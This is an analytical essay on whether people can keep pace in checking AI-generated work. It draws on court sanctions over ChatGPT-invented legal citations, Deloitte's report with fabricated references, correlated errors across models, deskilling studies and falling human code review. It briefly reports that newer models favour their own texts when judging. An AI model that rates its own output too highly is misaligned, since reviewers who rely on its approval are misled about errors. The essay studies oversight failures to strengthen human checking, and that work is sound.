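*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, shows how five false citations got past a large law firm, Butler Snow. The firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. William Cranford, one of the firm's lawyers, drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added what it gave him. Cranford filed the motions on 7 and 12 May 2025.

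| Who could have caught the error | What they did |
|---|---|
| Reeves, who added the citations | Did not look them up, although he knew the firm's policy on AI |
| Cranford, who signed and filed the motions | Checked the additions for grammar and typing errors |
| William Lunsford, who led the practice group | Did not review the first motion because of other work; received the second for final approval and asked for no changes |
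| Johnson's lawyers | Looked up the citations and told the court on 15 May |
| The judge | Searched for each case and could not find it |

Reeves was looking for cases to support what he thought was a well-established position, according to the firm's explanation in ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*. That may be why he did not check them, since he had no reason to doubt the rule and a false citation for a familiar rule looks much like a true one.

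Cranford's mistake is more instructive because he trusted the citations based on who had sent them. In the first motion, Reeves's additions were marked as changes, so Cranford could see which citations were new. He told the court that he did not normally check citations his supervisors added, and that he did not know Reeves had used ChatGPT. A citation from a partner had been a good sign that someone had read the case, but it stopped being one when the partner began copying from a chatbot.

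Each motion listed four lawyers, which suggested far more checking than had taken place. Two of them, Lunsford and Daniel Chism, said they had not helped draft or file the first motion, and Cranford had added another lawyer's name to the second by mistake. Johnson's lawyers had no special knowledge of AI, but they did better at checking. They had a reason to doubt the citations because the motions were against their client.

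The judge publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Artigliere (2025) points out in *When AI Policies Fail* that their firm, Butler Snow, already had an AI committee and written AI policies.

### What a group needs to catch an error

The Alabama case suggests that a group needs clear responsibility for checking. "Review the draft" can mean correcting the commas or opening every cited case, and everyone at Butler Snow could assume that someone else had opened the cases. Hicks lists four kinds of error in AI-written legal work and what catches each. A free database search exposes a case that doesn't exist. Someone has to read the decision to find out whether a real case supports the point. A citator, a service that tracks later rulings, shows whether another court has overturned the decision. Only a lawyer who knows the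 client is likely to notice that a brief concedes too much. A firm has to assign each of these checks to someone, though one person could do all four.

When people disclose that they used AI, the next person to handle the work knows which errors to look for. An order in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) describes an insurance case in which two firms represented the same client. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to the other firm without saying so. The lawyers there didn't ask, and nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing the resulting brief. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he tried to look up the cases.

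Telling people that an AI wrote something will not protect them if they then do nothing differently. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, replies were just as influential when people believed an AI had written them. A label is more useful if it prompts people to make a specific check.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the work or override the AI's output. Liu and colleagues argue that detection has limited value when nobody is authorised to pause the system or redirect a case. They cite the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, which calls for ways to appeal and override an AI system's decisions and to recover from failures.

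Formal authority may not be enough when a junior person would have to question a senior one. Cranford could have looked up Reeves's cases, but that meant checking his own supervisor's work. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Amy Edmondson of 51 manufacturing teams, in which teams whose members felt safe speaking up also showed more learning behaviour. The study is correlational and predates generative AI, so it offers only indirect support. A routine may work better than relying on courage, because if a firm requires whoever files a document to open every case it cites, opening one is no insult to the partner who added it.

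When someone reports an error, the group can learn more from it than how to fix one line. In the California case, the retired judge told the lawyers that he could not confirm two of the citations. They removed those two, thanked him for catching them and sent back a brief that still contained about half a dozen errors from the AI tools. They had treated each error as an isolated slip, but two invented cases in one brief were strong evidence that their source was unreliable. A lawyer who reported that concern within the firm would have had good reason to check the other 25 citations.

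People will report errors only if doing so doesn't harm them too much. Some courts have begun to reward candour. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Employers can go further, for instance by recording near misses without punishing the people who report them.

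Finally, groups have to set aside time for review. Lunsford skipped reviewing the first motion because he was busy with other work, and AI makes this more likely because it speeds up drafting but not necessarily checking. If five people each produce eight AI-assisted memos a day, and the only qualified reviewer needs 15 minutes for each memo, the reviews take ten hours a day. Liu and colleagues warn that a team may look well coordinated and still be fragile if every difficult case ends up with the same specialist. They argue that a team is safer when more than one person can correct mistakes and workers know how to find that help quickly.

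These five capacities are a reasonable reading of the cases, but nobody has shown how much each one reduces errors. Liu and colleagues describe the causal evidence on AI as still emerging. The capacities seem to depend on one another. A reviewer with plenty of time may spend it on the wrong check if nobody has told her where the text came from.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

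In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment.

The people who wrote the report had the first chance to catch this. Whoever added the references could have searched for each one in a library catalogue, which takes about a minute. Deloitte's original report did not mention GPT-4o, but the corrected version, published in October, disclosed its use on a system that the department licensed.

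Deloitte's own reviewers had the next chance to catch the errors. Much less is public about what they did than about what Butler Snow's lawyers did, so any explanation is partly a guess. A senior reviewer who reads a long report for its argument may never look at the reference list. If nobody told the reviewers that a model had helped write the report, they also had less reason to suspect that a citation was made up rather than misspelt.

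The department had the third chance to check. Its officials knew the compliance system well and could judge whether the findings made sense, but a client hires a large consultancy partly to avoid repeating the work. Deloitte's reputation probably discouraged the department from checking, as Reeves's seniority had discouraged Cranford. Each party could assume the other was responsible for checking the references.

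Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the report was published. It credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Any official could have searched for the title, but Rudge had a reason to because he knew what the professor worked on. Public reports on obscure subjects may never reach a reader with that kind of knowledge.

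Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but then it is unclear what purpose the references served. Rudge observed that the corrected report sometimes replaced a single false reference with several new ones, and argued that the original claims could not have rested on the evidence cited. A group that checks only whether each source exists would miss this problem.

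*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a failure similar to Deloitte's at another large consultancy, this time in a report about AI.

### Two approvals that count as little more than one

A second reviewer helps most when their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and a reviewer misses 30% of the errors but never rejects a right answer. An answer that one reviewer approves has about a 3.2% chance of being wrong. If a second reviewer also misses 30% of errors, independently of the first, both will miss 9%, and an answer that both approve has about a 1% chance of being wrong.

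If the second reviewer uses the same AI model as the first and misses 80% of the errors the first one missed, both will miss 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, of the errors. An answer with two approvals then has about a 2.6% chance of being wrong, so the second approval adds very little. Anyone who assumes the two approvals are independent will think the answer is more than twice as safe as it is.

Models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to the same test questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Reviewing with a model from another company therefore helps less than one might hope, and reviewers may not even choose a different company's model. In an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, half of the court cases that named an AI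 tool involved some version of ChatGPT.

A model may also rate its own writing too highly. According to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, researchers repeated old tests on newer models and found that the models rarely invented academic sources any more, but favoured their own texts over those of people and other models more strongly than before. The analysis was published as a blog post and was not peer reviewed. If the finding holds up, a model's approval of its own draft deserves less weight than its approval of someone else's.

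Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who ran a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases it cited, 14 did not exist. If each round had independently caught half of the fake cases, the brief would have had to start with about 112 of them for 14 to remain. The rounds may have missed the same fakes each time, or they may not have tested whether the cases existed. Either way, the three rounds together provided almost no check. Despite a warning, the lawyer also filed false citations in later documents, and the judge entered a default judgment against his client.

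The remedy is to use a different kind of evidence at each stage. The search tool that Hicks describes checks a citation against more than 18 million in a database of court records, so it is not prone to inventing cases as a chatbot is. Giving a model access to a legal database is less reliable than searching the database directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools of this kind gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better.

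People can share errors without using the same software. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and others in which doctors read chest X-rays less accurately after receiving wrong advice, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. So a second doctor who sees the first one's diagnosis before looking at the X-ray is not fully independent. It would be better for the second doctor to read the X-ray first and compare notes afterwards, although that takes longer.

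### Software that nobody on the team understands

A team with clear responsibilities and plenty of time can still lose the knowledge its members need to correct one another. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, saw this in a course where student teams built software products. By the eighth week, one team was stuck because simple changes kept breaking other parts of its product. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

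Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls this gradual loss of shared understanding cognitive debt. Programmers already use the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make it harder to change later. Cognitive debt can be high even when the code is clean, because it depends on what people understand about the program. She adds a third kind, intent debt, which builds up when nobody writes down what the software is for or why the team chose one design over another.

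In Storey's account, AI speeds this up because a programmer who writes code by hand has to work out at least part of how it behaves, while one who accepts generated code does not. The generated code may work perfectly, and a colleague then builds on it with more generated code. When a fault appears, neither programmer can tell whether it lies in the first part, the second or the way they fit together. The team also loses track of who understands what, because its members have been asking the AI instead of each other.

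Storey wants a software team's combined knowledge to be enough to change the system safely. She doesn't require any one member to understand everything, since no one on a large team ever has. Warning signs include developers who are reluctant to touch the code, changes with unexpected results, and a single person whose departure everyone fears.

Her remedies make people explain things to one another. Developers can review each other's code, or walk colleagues through code they did not write. They can record the reasons for a decision when they make it, because reasons are hard to recover later. Since code is now easy to generate, a team might rebuild a feature to understand it again. She is wary of having AI write all the explanations, because this can make a team appear to understand when it does not.

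Storey offers an argument and a telling anecdote, but does not measure cognitive debt or compare teams with and without AI. Student teams got stuck long before AI could write code. She also relies on Shaw and Nave's idea of cognitive surrender, but their experiments tested individuals on short puzzles, so they are weak evidence about teams working over several months. The practical worry still holds, because if nobody on a team understands a system, telling one member to approve the AI's changes does not provide a real check.

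### The reviewer who takes the blame

Giving someone responsibility without the means to exercise it may protect the organisation more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

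One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions they had little practice in handling, because their routine flying was automated. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, who did make serious mistakes, but the design of the automation had helped make such mistakes likely, much as Bainbridge had warned.

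A reviewer is in a moral crumple zone when they are blamed for an error they could not have caught with the time, knowledge and authority they had. The reviewer who has 90 seconds for a five-minute check could not catch the error in most documents. If a faulty summary harms someone, her signature will make it easy to blame her, even though her manager set the quota. Cranford, by contrast, had only a few new citations to look up and had access to legal databases, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone stopped him from checking. The court had good grounds to hold him responsible, even though he did not know that ChatGPT was involved.

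One answer is to put more of the liability on the organisation. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes an argument, filed under the name of the security expert Bruce Schneier, that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would then be as liable for a summary written by AI as for one written by an employee. This would give companies a reason to pay for proper checks, because they could no longer save money by blaming the software.

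Judges have reasons to punish individuals as well. The Alabama judge wrote that modest fines were not deterring lawyers, and a lawyer who expects the firm to pay may take less care. But she did not sanction Butler Snow, so the firm's written policies may have helped it while its reviewing habits went unpunished. Organisations might invest more in real checks if courts also asked how they had divided the work and how much time the reviewers had.

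### What the EU's AI Act asks of people

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to settle some of this in advance. In its original form, which applied from 2 February 2025, Article 4 required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. It took account of people's knowledge and the setting in which they used the system, which fits a relational idea of readiness quite well.

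In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to lift this duty from companies and have the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy instead. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Parliament and the member states then negotiated and that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Employers' obligations now depend on the amended wording of Article 4, because the 2024 text and the Commission's proposal placed the duty on different parties.

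Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

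The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 14 would probably not have applied to the Deloitte report or the Alabama motions even in Europe, since the Act does not list using a chatbot to find references as a high-risk use.

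Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The common objection that a law can require a reviewer but not a competent one is therefore slightly unfair to the Act. However, the Act does not set a test of competence or limit how many decisions one person may review in an hour. An inspector can easily confirm that a reviewer attended a course, but it is much harder to find out whether she would notice a wrong recommendation late on a busy afternoon.

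Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, generally requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately. The rule is sensible if they really work separately. If both look at the same suggested match and confidence score, they may make the same mistake, and the second confirmation will add little.

Naming automation bias in a law does not remove it either, since people can know the right response and still follow a bad suggestion, as the pilots with the false engine alert did. The duty to let people override the system may help more, because it lets a reviewer who has spotted an error act on it.

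US courts rely on signatures instead. UNC Law Library reports that one state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. A rule like this makes clear who is responsible and takes little effort to follow. But the Butler Snow lawyers already had a duty to check, and Cranford told the judge that he understood what his signature meant.

### Habits that rules cannot supply

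Rules work better in workplaces where people are used to questioning one another. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina asked hundreds of experts what would keep individuals and societies resilient as AI spreads. Its *Epistemic Vigilance* collects 13 of their essays. These are opinions, useful here mainly for showing where thoughtful people disagree.

Erhardt Graeff, who teaches social and computer science at Olin College of Engineering, wants schools and workplaces to reward slow reasoning, explanation and disagreement as well as fast correct answers, and to treat an AI's recommendation as a starting point. He also wants more places where people meet face to face to discuss decisions. These changes would help with the problem at Butler Snow, where nobody was in the habit of questioning a partner's citation. They would also take up time, and a firm that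 rewards disagreement in general may get a lot of it about unimportant things.

Dino Osmanagić, who runs a local AI group in Linz, Austria, puts more weight on communities. He says people need places to compare experiences, voice doubts and develop shared norms for using AI. At hackathons his group helped organise, some teams questioned the AI's output, while others treated the AI as a shortcut and struggled when it was wrong. He does not think technical skill explained the difference. He also says the people willing to slow things down are usually a minority. A group that depends on them is vulnerable when they are absent, which is a reason to make review routine.

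Helen Edwards, co-founder of the Artificiality Institute, is sceptical of treating resilience as a set of skills to train and measure. She argues that an organisation can meet every target and still be fragile because it has measured what was easy to measure. Butler Snow's policies and committee fit her description. She would instead have people keep their own notes and ways of thinking alongside the AI's, even when the AI's are better, to guard against a dependence they might not notice. That seems wise for work where a serious error is possible, but an employer would reasonably want to know whether it prevents errors, and would have to measure its effects to find out, despite her doubts about such measurement.

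## Why readiness can fall behind capability

Edwards's worry about a dependence that people don't notice belongs to a broader argument, which holds that AI systems are improving faster than people are learning to judge them. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems' capabilities, and people's use of them, are growing quickly.
2. People's capacities to evaluate the output grow slowly, or shrink as they use AI.
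3. More capable systems produce work that is harder to evaluate.
4. Nothing else makes up the difference.

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions change material life first, and that the laws and customs that depend on it adjust later. He called this delay cultural lag. In one of his examples, factory machines were injuring large numbers of American workers by the late nineteenth century, but most states did not pass compensation laws until after 1910. That lag lasted for decades and then largely ended, so evidence that people are behind AI today does not show that they will stay behind.

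When AI systems improve, people become less ready only if they hand over harder tasks, hand over more work than they can check, or become worse at checking. Suppose none of these happens, and a shopkeeper asks a chatbot the same kinds of tax question every year. If its error rate falls from 10% to 2% and she checks its answers as well as before, she will get a good result more often, which makes her more ready under the working definition.

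### How fast capability and use are growing

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

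Several estimates from 2026 have the horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, doubling about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the trend may not hold for medical advice or contracts. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the finished work takes to check. Someone who always gives a model tasks at its horizon will keep getting failures half the time, however good models become.

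AI use has also grown quickly. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which over 70% of software developers said they used AI every day.

### Failing to learn

People often use "deskilling" for three different things. A student who lets a chatbot do her exercises may never learn algebra. A doctor who relies on an AI system may lose an ability. Someone else may keep an ability but give up sooner on hard problems. Practice without AI might help the student and the doctor, but the third person may mainly need a reason to persist.

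The evidence is best for failing to learn. In an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice than students without it, but 17% worse in an exam without AI. These percentages are relative, so if students without access averaged 60 marks in the exam, those with it would average about 50. Because the researchers assigned access at random, the AI very probably caused the difference. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a version of the AI that worked more like a tutor did less harm. The experiment covered one subject over one semester.

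*Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for the same effect outside experiments, in ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which they solve by moving parts of a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, but did not detectably change among the youngest students, in Grade 5. In a separate placement test, college students also answered word problems relatively faster after the release, but only when nobody supervised the test.

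The students also seem to have learned less. On randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student with a 70% chance of answering correctly, that would be a drop to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. If students used AI whenever they could, that would explain both the fall and the rise, which a change in the curriculum or the student population would not easily explain.

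This inference is indirect, because the researchers never observed anyone using AI. The students in the practice data were not the same group as those in the placement tests, so nobody can link an individual's skipped exercises to their wrong answers. The estimate of lost learning is based on 6,698 supervised answers, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. Even so, the result agrees with Bastani's experiment, which, unlike this study, used random assignment.

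### Losing a skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Once the system was in place, the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

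In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies performed without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the effect is real, long experience did not prevent it.

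Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the centres' caseload rose from 795 to 1,382 colonoscopies. The doctors may have been examining different patients or working faster. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

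The results with the AI switched on are also puzzling, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than before they had the system. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated. Another possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), so any loss may have been confined to less dangerous growths.

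A Norwegian trial reported a different result in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9% of examinations before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

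Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors detected less often. And the AI had made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they used it, so they may never have depended on it.

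However, the Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall in their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after the AI was removed, and they had gained up to two years' experience by then, which could have hidden a decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss, the Polish one. It is therefore plausible but unproven that doctors lose skills through AI.

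### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5, which they could ask for the answer to each one. The researchers then removed access to GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. A control group solved the same problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

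| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, after a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment could have been due to chance. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had the AI could avoid being dropped by copying its answers. The pretest in the second experiment removed that flaw, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

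Skipped problems account for only part of the difference. In the first experiment, people who had used AI correctly solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% in the control group. The control group had just practised a dozen fraction problems unaided, so some of the gap probably comes from what that group had learned rather than from anything the AI users had lost.

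How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The participants chose how to use the AI, so those who mainly asked for answers may have already been less interested in the task, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

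All of this happened within about 15 minutes. *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), a news agency report in the South China Morning Post, says that AI diminished people's results "in the long run", but the researchers tested them immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Someone who has just lost a helpful tool and earns nothing for a right answer may be annoyed rather than less able to persist.

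In a much-publicised study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. Engagement was lowest among those using ChatGPT. The sample was small, and only 18 people returned for the session in which participants switched between working with and without ChatGPT. Lower engagement is also weak evidence of lasting harm, because a brain probably does less when a machine does part of the work.

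These studies tested whether people could do the work alone, not whether they had become worse at catching an AI's mistakes. Bainbridge's argument connects the two, since supervisors need knowledge that they gain by doing the work. But a student who can't solve an equation may still be able to check a solution by substituting it back in. Readiness can fall behind capability even while people's abilities improve, if the amount or difficulty of the work they have to check grows faster.

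### Twice as much code and less human review

The clearest evidence that checking can fall behind comes from a software company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

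The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of the increase. After adjusting for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

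Total volume grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If each reviewer spent the same hours as before, the time available per change would have roughly halved. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The table converts these shares into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in the earlier period.

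| What happened to the pull request | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at rose ninefold. Software took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

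The usual signs of quality changed little. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These figures would look the same whether review was working well or problems were going unnoticed. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect. Careful reviewers catch 40, and 10 get through. If developers soon notice and revert half of those, there will be five reverts. Hurried reviewers might catch only 20 and let 30 through. If developers soon notice and revert just one in six of those, because fewer people now know the code well, there will again be five reverts. The revert rate is 0.5% in both cases, but careful review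 leaves five hidden defects in the program and hurried review leaves 25.

The merge rate cannot settle the matter either, because it includes changes approved unread as well as those approved after careful study. He and his colleagues accept that their measures miss defects that surface later, and conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. To find out more, the company could plant known defects in its review queue, or trace later failures to the changes that caused them and compare the changes people reviewed with those they didn't.

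Reviewers also seem to have taken AI-written changes seriously. The researchers compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month and found that AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. In open-source software, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments on average than those from people. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment.

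*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider survey covering 224 organisations involved in AI, suggests that people are reviewing code less closely in general. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, both on code written with AI and on code written without it. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, but that difference disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally. This is consistent with busy reviewers skimming everything, though they might also comment less because the code has fewer faults.

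This evidence shows that people have more work to evaluate, but not that each piece is harder to evaluate. The median pull request at He's company grew from 35 lines to 61, which is still short enough to read in one sitting. There is stronger evidence that evaluation is getting harder in fields where AI has begun to produce work that few people could, such as the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. Even there, a computer can check some of the proofs.

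### What might close the gap

Better models make fewer mistakes, so people whose tasks stay the same generally have less to check. By the checking rule, a lower error rate can make a check not worth the effort, and skipping it is then sensible. This is the most obvious objection to the idea that readiness can fall behind capability, but it is weaker when people use models more. If output triples, as it did at He's company, the error rate has to fall by about two thirds to keep the number of errors constant. The extra work also brings benefits, so more errors in total need not mean more harm than good. But people also respond to better models by giving them harder tasks, on which the models err more often.

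To show that falling error rates are closing the gap, researchers would need to measure the harm from undetected errors in the work people actually give to AI, as that work changes. A rising score on a fixed test would not be enough. Charlotin's count of court decisions about invented material fell from quarter to quarter in 2026, which is an encouraging sign of the right kind, although the count includes only the fakes somebody noticed.

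AI can also help with the checking, for example by writing critiques that point to a specific error. Automated review rose at He's company and quality did not visibly collapse, which is consistent with AI reviewers doing a useful job. But they may not save people much work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, an AI system that comments on proposed changes. After adoption, the maintainers, who decide what to merge, reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and about 10% more pull requests. The additional comments may have been worth the time they took to read.

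A fair test would give two groups of reviewers an hour each to find defects planted in the same code, and let only one group use an AI reviewer. If that group found more defects, false alarms didn't cancel out the benefit, and this held as the AI-written code became more complex, AI would be helping human checking keep pace.

Experience is a third possible remedy. Developers at He's company clearly learned to produce more with AI, since their output rose by only about 12% when they started using it and doubled after about nine months. This does not show that they became better at spotting faults. Quick feedback on whether the AI was right may help with that, as Shaw and Nave's puzzle study suggested, though their participants also earned a bonus. Programmers get such feedback automatically when their code crashes, but patients who follow poor advice often get none.

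The inexperienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% when the AI showed them polyps on the screen. After the AI was removed, their rate was not reliably higher than before, so they may not have learned what to look for. Researchers could test for learning more directly by planting errors in the same users' work over several months. If users came to reject more of the errors without also rejecting more correct answers, experience would be narrowing the gap between readiness and capability.

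People have worried about earlier tools and mostly coped. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will weaken people's memories. Teachers later had similar fears about calculators. Some of these fears probably came true without doing much harm, because a person who is slow at long division can nearly always reach a calculator. Research on the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s found that they raised productivity only after companies had reorganised work and people had learned new skills, a delay of the kind the sociologist William Ogburn called cultural lag.

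The comparison with calculators is only partly reassuring. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* argues that students offload work to a calculator but can surrender to a chatbot. It also claims that earlier tools caused no decline in retention like the one it found, but it did not measure any earlier tool. A more important difference is that calculators are almost never wrong. Losing a skill matters little when the tool is that reliable, but much more when the user needs the skill to notice the tool's mistakes. If people who grew up with AI were as good as earlier generations at the tasks that still need a person, including catching AI errors, this fear would be as unfounded as the earlier ones.

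### The gap depends on the task

People can fall behind AI, even if they lose no skills, when they take on AI-assisted work faster than they can extend their checking, and when mistakes take a long time to come to light. The evidence does not support the broader claim that people are becoming less ready for AI in general. Readiness for a fixed task can improve because the model does, and in some fields people can check results with little effort however capable the model becomes.

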